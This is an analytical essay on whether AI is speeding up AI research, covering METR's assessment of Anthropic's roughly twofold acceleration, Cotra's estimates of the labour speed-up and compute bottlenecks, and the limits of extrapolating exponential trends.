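METR estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

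If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the same figure. People were still essential to this progress. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

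The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check the central judgment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

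Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Still, METR has criticised the company, concluding in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026).

Whether the true figure is above or below two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference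 between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that the speed-up is roughly tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

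The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Cotra measures capability as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them g_C for compute and g_A for algorithms. If total growth doubles while compute keeps to its old trend, algorithms must now grow at 2(g_A + g_C) − g_C, which is faster than before by a factor of

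2 + g_C / g_A.

Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, assuming that compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much growth as algorithms did. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the factor would be 3.5. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computing power. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

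R = L^α · E^(1−α)

R is the rate of research, L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. She assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so α = 1/2, and that AI has not changed E. Labour must then rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year, they have improved at twice that rate for six months, and r, the returns to research, is 1.2. Algorithms are now √3, or 1.73, times better than on the old trend, and each further percentage gain takes 1.73^(1/1.2) = 1.58 times as much research. Keeping the doubled pace requires 2 × 1.58 = 3.16 times the old research rate and 3.16², or ten, times the labour. Cotra doesn't give these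 numbers, but they lead to her estimate of about ten.

The answer depends heavily on α. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions about the past six months.

| Weight of labour (α) | Labour needed for 2× faster algorithms | Labour needed for 3× | Labour needed for 2×, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× | 5.2× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× | 8.1× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× | 10× |
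| 0.4 | 5.7× | 16× | 18× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× | 46× |

If experiments matter much more than labour, with α at 0.3, AI could have caused the doubling only by making researchers 46 times as productive. That is hard to believe, so someone who accepts this value of α should doubt that AI caused the doubling.

Kwa (2026), writing as an individual researcher at METR, calculates that a 3.5-fold speed-up of labour is enough for the same doubling. He uses α = 0.55 and applies the formula directly to overall progress, which leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. Those two steps, rather than a disagreement about how much labour matters, account for most of the gap between 3.5 and 10.

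Speeding up labour tenfold also achieves much more than hiring ten times the staff, because people working side by side get in each other's way and duplicate work. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold, which is close to her own estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

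### How much faster do people work?

The best evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from a controlled trial. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

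That result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the data unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gain more from AI than those who agreed, so the trial would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them, so a reliable trial may no longer be possible.

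Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI wrote much of their code. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated the real gain using a Cobb–Douglas function, which gives a total speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up. The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

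Kwa's estimate changes more if code written with AI differs from what people would have written by hand. In the 2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate web page for a small internal project. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central figure, which by his formula would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7.

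This matches the figure derived from METR's assessment, but the agreement means less than it seems to, because the code figures come from the spring, METR's estimate comes from the autumn, and both rely on Anthropic's data. Cotra's assumptions also give a much smaller gain from the same 2.5-fold speed-up of labour. If α = 1/2 and compute and algorithms contributed equally to past progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

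OpenAI describes a similar change in its own research. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to increase by less. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI both set the goal and measured whether it had been met, and its later success rates for agents suggest that the intern still needs close supervision.

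None of this tests whether AI can choose which experiments to run, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed and interpreted the experiments, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so coding skill could not explain the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

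The test had only eight tasks, and such tasks give quicker feedback than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year. But the best human attempt is a demanding standard for comparison, and the result bears directly on the most common argument against runaway growth.

### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

That argument is that extra researchers, human or artificial, soon run out of computing power to test their ideas. The Cobb–Douglas function can't represent a hard limit of this kind, because with enough labour its output grows forever. Economists use a more general formula for inputs that are hard to substitute for each other:

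R = [½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, the pace of research cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level, however much labour AI supplies.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research speed with 10× labour | Highest possible speed |
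|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 5× |
| 1 | 3.2× | no limit |

If AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 looks too low. An elasticity of 0.7 would fit the present speed-up but cap any speed-up at fivefold. We therefore can't tell from present data whether a limit is close. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

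Compute for experiments may also have grown faster than usual. METR's confident statement is about *training* compute, and a company can run more experiments without training larger models. If experiments took a growing share of Anthropic's fast-rising spending on computing, some of the apparent gain from AI would have come from spending more on experiments.

Better research taste would ease the compute bottleneck, because an AI that needs fewer experiments to get the same answer can do more research with the same compute. If the 2.3-fold efficiency gain from *TasteVal* carried over to a whole laboratory, and compute had a weight of 0.45, research would go about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45) with no new chips.

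### Estimates of r for AI software

Growth in AI software can accelerate by itself only if r is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, so growth might or might not accelerate by itself.

We can see why it is so wide by dividing the recent growth rate of algorithms by that of research effort, as with chips. Suppose the number of researchers grows 1.75-fold a year and their compute triples each year. The first figure is the middle of a range that dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses for capability researchers, and the second is the rate Kwa gives. With Kwa's weights, research effort grows by 1.75^0.55 × 3^0.45, or 2.2-fold a year. The answer then depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

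| Algorithmic progress per year | r | r if compute for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 10-fold | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The last column multiplies r by 0.55, because only the labour part of research effort can grow if the number of chips stays the same. At threefold progress a year, a feedback loop that also brought in more compute would accelerate, while one that relied on better software alone would fade. Published estimates of algorithmic progress extend beyond this range, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI software is above or below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of useful AI labour, but the actual increase may be larger or smaller.

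### Davidson's three links

*Updates from METR report* (2026), by Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour makes research more effective overall, and more effective research produces better AI. An intelligence explosion would require the whole loop to be strong enough to accelerate while compute stays fixed, and one weak link could prevent that.

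Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link the most. Research labour seems to have grown a lot while Anthropic's index rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress, so each gain in capability brought more labour than he expected.

He considers the second link only slightly stronger than before. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But this is consistent with the view he finds more plausible, that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, as the transformer's growing advantage over older designs suggests, and extra labour can't replace those runs.

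The third link looks a bit stronger to Davidson because some of the acceleration apparently came from AI progress becoming easier. He points out that if progress doubled and AI labour was not the reason, ordinary research must have become more productive, unless hiring or the growth of compute for experiments also sped up. Whether the cause was AI labour or more productive research, part of the loop is stronger than people thought.

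This seems right, but the evidence for the first link is indirect because nobody has measured the increase in labour. Cotra inferred her tenfold figure from the doubling of progress, using assumed values for the other two links. If experiments matter less than she assumes, a smaller increase in labour would explain the same doubling, making the first link weaker and the second stronger. Davidson thinks the evidence for accelerating progress is far from overwhelming and that "it could still go either way".

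### Other explanations for the speed-up

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt an earlier breakthrough. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models caused the roughly twofold acceleration of 2024 on Epoch AI's index, while progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. The second could have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning.

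This explanation fits the timing and size of the change well. It is also partly compatible with METR's view, since METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025 and claims only that AI is the main reason progress is *still* fast. But that distinction depends on the redacted evidence. According to dprkay, METR's assessment quotes one Anthropic researcher who favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

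Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Training a much larger model could also have produced a jump. When dprkay redrew METR's chart to allow for a jump at the first Mythos model, growth afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one. The error bars are so wide, dprkay warns, that the whole pattern could be noise.

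Training on more tasks like those in the benchmarks could also inflate the index, because the scores of Anthropic's models would rise faster than their general ability. METR also notes that the company's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes recent differences harder to measure. The finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic may also be unusual, because it has some of the strongest internal models and uses them heavily. Other companies could be getting less help from AI. One laboratory is enough to show that self-driven growth is possible, but the field as a whole would progress more slowly if other companies were getting less help.

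### A faster pace or a rising one?

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, the doubling might not last. A one-off tenfold rise in labour would give only a temporary burst, so AI would have to contribute more and more to sustain the doubled pace. With the numbers used above for Cotra's third step, AI's multiplier on labour would have to rise about sixfold every year just to keep algorithms improving twice as fast as before, and faster still for progress to accelerate further. If Anthropic's index keeps climbing at its present rate through 2027 without faster growth in compute or staff, that alone would be good evidence that the feedback is getting stronger.

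Some signs suggest that AI's contribution is rising. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In April 2026 the company said AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling, and by August it privately estimated the effect at just under twofold. The doubling every three months in *TasteVal* would be more than fast enough if research labour as a whole grew at the same rate.

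The pattern is much less clear on the index itself. For its main estimate, METR compares one straight line with a steeper one, which shows a single change of pace. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic moved about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, which would mean growth is still speeding up. The published scores are too few and too noisy to show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

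## Can past growth be projected into the future?

Extending an exponential trend for a few years often works fairly well if the forecaster allows for large errors. Over longer periods the past curve is a poor guide, because its early part contains almost no information about where it will level off. Forecasters have made mistakes both by extending growth too far and by expecting it to stop too soon. Knowing what causes the growth and how long those causes can last helps more than extending the curve.

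### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

The exponential e^t and two logistic curves, with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000, all start at 1 and at first grow at almost the same rate.

| Time (t) | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 146 | 129 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,297 | 749 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

At t = 3 the three curves are within 2% of each other. Someone whose measurements were off by 5% could not tell which curve would stop at 1,000, which would stop at 10,000 and which would keep growing. By t = 8 the exponential is four times as high as the lowest curve.

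Dividing the logistic formula by the exponential gives K / (K − 1 + e^t), where K is the ceiling. The logistic curve therefore falls below the exponential by almost exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is about 2% lower at 2% of the ceiling and about 50% lower at half the ceiling. Measurement errors of 10% can hide the ceiling until the curve is a tenth of the way up, and errors of a factor of two until it is halfway. METR's margins of error for the best AI models are wider than a factor of two.

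Averaging many measurements helps, but forecasters also have to estimate the growth rate from the same data. A slightly lower but steady growth rate can look just like the start of a slowdown.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* for the number of people in the world:

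N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The formula reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. They reasoned that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. In their fit, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, which corresponds to p close to 2 in the feedback equation.

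The actual figures in the table are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The formula did well for over thirty years. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

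By then the forecast had already failed on the growth rate. The formula implies growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at just over 2% in the late 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. But population was already larger than the formula predicted, so the total stayed above the prediction for about twenty more years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was still working long after the cause of the growth had weakened.

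The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop. More people had meant more technology, which supported more people, but population growth slowed even as technology improved. Alexander suggests that AI could make growth self-driven again by turning money into researchers.

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect an infinite population. They wanted governments to reduce average family size to just above two children, and in 1962 they answered critics with an article on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". A projection shows where a trend would lead if its causes stayed the same, while a forecast also requires a judgment that those causes will stay the same.

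### Forecasts of a slowdown

Theodore Modis predicted the opposite, that accelerating change would level off. In 2002 he listed 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and treated them as equally important. This let him measure the change each one brought as one divided by the number of years until the next. An S-curve fitted to these values put the next two milestones in about 2033 and 2078, while an exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

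No such milestones appeared on the dates the exponential predicted. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), Modis took the first three missed dates as support for the S-curve, and in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he said the same about all five.

This test was weaker than it seems, because Modis's exponential rises with the number of milestones rather than with time. In his model, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. That growth is hyperbolic, so the model's failure is not evidence against growth by a constant percentage a year.

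The S-curve forecast also turned out to be wrong. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone expected in 2033, so the gap after the internet, which he dates to 1995, was 28 years instead of 38. After refitting the curve to 14 milestones in human history, he expects the next one between 2050 and 2052 and longer and longer gaps after that. He still concludes that change is at its peak, as he told Adler in 2005.

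The predicted peak seems to move later as time passes, and nobody can test the new date for another quarter of a century. The list of milestones also leaves a lot of room for choice. An acquaintance once told Modis that Facebook belonged on it. Modis accepts that recent events look bigger than old ones, but thinks a handful of the most important milestones would still look important later. It is harder to be sure of that for something that happened three years ago than for the domestication of fire. As with Huebner's failed forecast of a decline in invention, the smooth curve makes the prediction look more certain than the data justify.

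### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

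The January forecast began with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours and had come out some 13 months before the end of the forecast period. The result depends on which stretch of the past one extends:

- At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, five hours becomes 18.
- At the 4.3 months that METR found for the period since 2023, it becomes 41.
- At the 2.9 months for the period since 2024, it becomes 112.

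Cotra's median was close to the first figure, with a small addition in case progress had sped up. The mistake came from giving too much weight to older data. It had nothing to do with S-curves, because all three projections are exponential.

By late November METR's longest reported horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week, which was at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The January forecast was therefore too low, but perhaps not by as much as it seemed in March. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows from 24 hours to 40 in less than three months, so a forecast can be far off on the level but only slightly off on the date.

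The measurements are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the February result did not rule out a horizon above 24 hours, or one barely longer than that of Opus 4.5. Cotra also relied on the fact that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

Task length may become a poor measure of AI ability as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they can usually divide a month-long project. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't have to fit together. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might be able to handle projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching gain in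 ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

### How well do technology trends hold in general?

A few famous failures don't show how often trends fail. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts against the historical costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. For each year in the record, they extended the trend using only the preceding six years of data. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

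They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error of a forecast, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The second, τ²/m, comes from getting the slope of the trend wrong. It grows with the square of the distance but shrinks as the record gets longer.

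Six years of data contain five yearly changes. For a forecast six years ahead, the formula gives (4/2) × (6 + 36/5) = 26.4. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is the square root of this times K, or about 5.1K. The table applies this to solar modules and transistors, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of μ and K.

| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per year (continuous rate) | 10% | 50% |
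| Typical yearly shock (K) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Predicted fall over six years | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |
| Typical error with 6 years of data | 2.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Typical error with 17 years of data | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold |

Six years of data on solar modules are nearly useless for forecasting the next six years, because the typical error is larger than the predicted change. The error for transistors is even larger, but the forecast is much more informative because the trend is so steep.

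The actual errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which roughly doubled the squared error. A typical forecast for solar modules would then be off by a factor of about three. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there were also signs that progress was slightly slower than the trends implied.

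These results are encouraging for short projections, but they describe technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar. A forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to drop.

The method also assumes that whatever caused the past trend will continue. It uses no information about research budgets, factories or demand, and treats μ as constant. A constant μ seems to have been a fair approximation for most of the 53 technologies, since longer records gave better forecasts, up to the maximum tested of 16 yearly changes. It was a worse approximation for time horizons, where Cotra went wrong by relying on the longest record, because the pace had changed.

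Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on this rule were only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both methods predict exponential progress when production grows exponentially, so it is hard to tell from past data which is right. Their forecasts would differ if production stalled, because Wright's law would then predict that costs would nearly stop falling. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from past data whether AI progress depends on computing or on time.

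### Money, chips, electricity and data

Extending an AI trend into the future assumes that its inputs will keep growing. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, a higher growth rate than mobile phone use or solar power reached at their peaks. The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. A run of that size would use about 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. At the recent pace of fivefold a year, companies would reach it in the spring of 2029.

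Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also judged that companies could sustain growth in computing, investment, data and energy until 2030, though it did not claim that doing so would be profitable. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Automated research could instead speed up growth.

Money may run short before the physical limits matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the leading laboratories have so far raised their spending even faster, with Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

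Frontier labs can sustain fourfold yearly growth in computing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total, and fourfold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

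Growth in the supply of new AI chips has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Longer building times could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and finishing the project. A company can build a small cluster quickly, see whether the resulting model sells, and then order a bigger one. If a data centre takes four or five years to build, the company has to commit the money long before it knows whether the model will sell. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

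Longer training runs cannot make up the difference for long. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. By its figures, if runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold.

Data are the hardest input to project. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029, about when it expects money to run short unless AI is a transformative commercial success. It also doubts that reasoning training creates new abilities rather than bringing out ones the model already has. That doubt looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026. The commercial condition also looks easier to meet, since Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but the money still depends on meeting it. The post estimates that, after a slowdown, repeating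 this decade's growth in computing would take until about 2050.

### What would slower computing do to capabilities?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to calculate this. It assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a 1% rise in that product raises the horizon by γ%, the horizon grows at a rate of γ · (g_C + g_A), where g_C and g_A are the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency.

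Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also use compute. In the long run, algorithms improve r times as fast as experimental compute grows, where r is the returns to research. If experiments and training both keep a constant share of all computing, the growth rate of the horizon is

g_horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g_C

If γ and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If the laboratories' computing grew only as fast as new capacity does worldwide, 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its exponential growth rate would fall by about 43%, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 6.3.

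Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with much the same methods at different sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it flattened a little for the largest models. They then projected the horizon using OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay would be seven years at 80% reliability.

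These dates already look too late. A working month is about 167 hours, two doublings beyond a working week, so at the current pace AI models would reach that length in 2027. The faster growth since 2024 also casts doubt on the growth model, because training compute did not speed up in the same way. Either γ and r are not constant or something else has contributed. This could be research done by AI, which the main model leaves out by treating compute as the only input to better algorithms. An appendix adds labour, and in that version a fast-growing supply of AI researchers could offset part of a compute slowdown. The size of the offset depends on how easily their work can replace experiments.

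Slower growth in computing would not suddenly stop AI progress. Epoch AI expects no "wall", because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models. Companies are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

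### Every exponential ends, but when?

Limits like these underlie a common objection to AI forecasts, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Alexander, accepts this but argues that growth need not slow just when someone draws the chart. For years, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. The essay's top example of such mistakes is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons, which the next models exceeded.

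The essay agrees that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand its causes. For example, an engineer could have worked out roughly how fast a given type of jet engine can go. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that is T years old has a probability of T / (T + s) of lasting at least s more years. If AI's rapid growth began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

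That figure depends on the starting date. The faster pace since the first reasoning models is a little over two years old, so Lindy's law gives it almost a 50% chance of ending within two more years. The law can also fail badly when people know more about a trend than its age. In 1960 the population formula had fitted for nearly two thousand years, so Lindy's law would have given it about a 1% chance of breaking down within the next twenty years. But it was clear from the formula itself that it had to fail before 2026.

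The argument that a ceiling must exist also gives no estimate of how high it is. Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve that levels off at one working month. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be about a quarter of the way to the ceiling, and would have arrived about six weeks later than under exponential growth. If the ceiling were a working year of 2,000 hours, the delay would be about three days. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect either delay.
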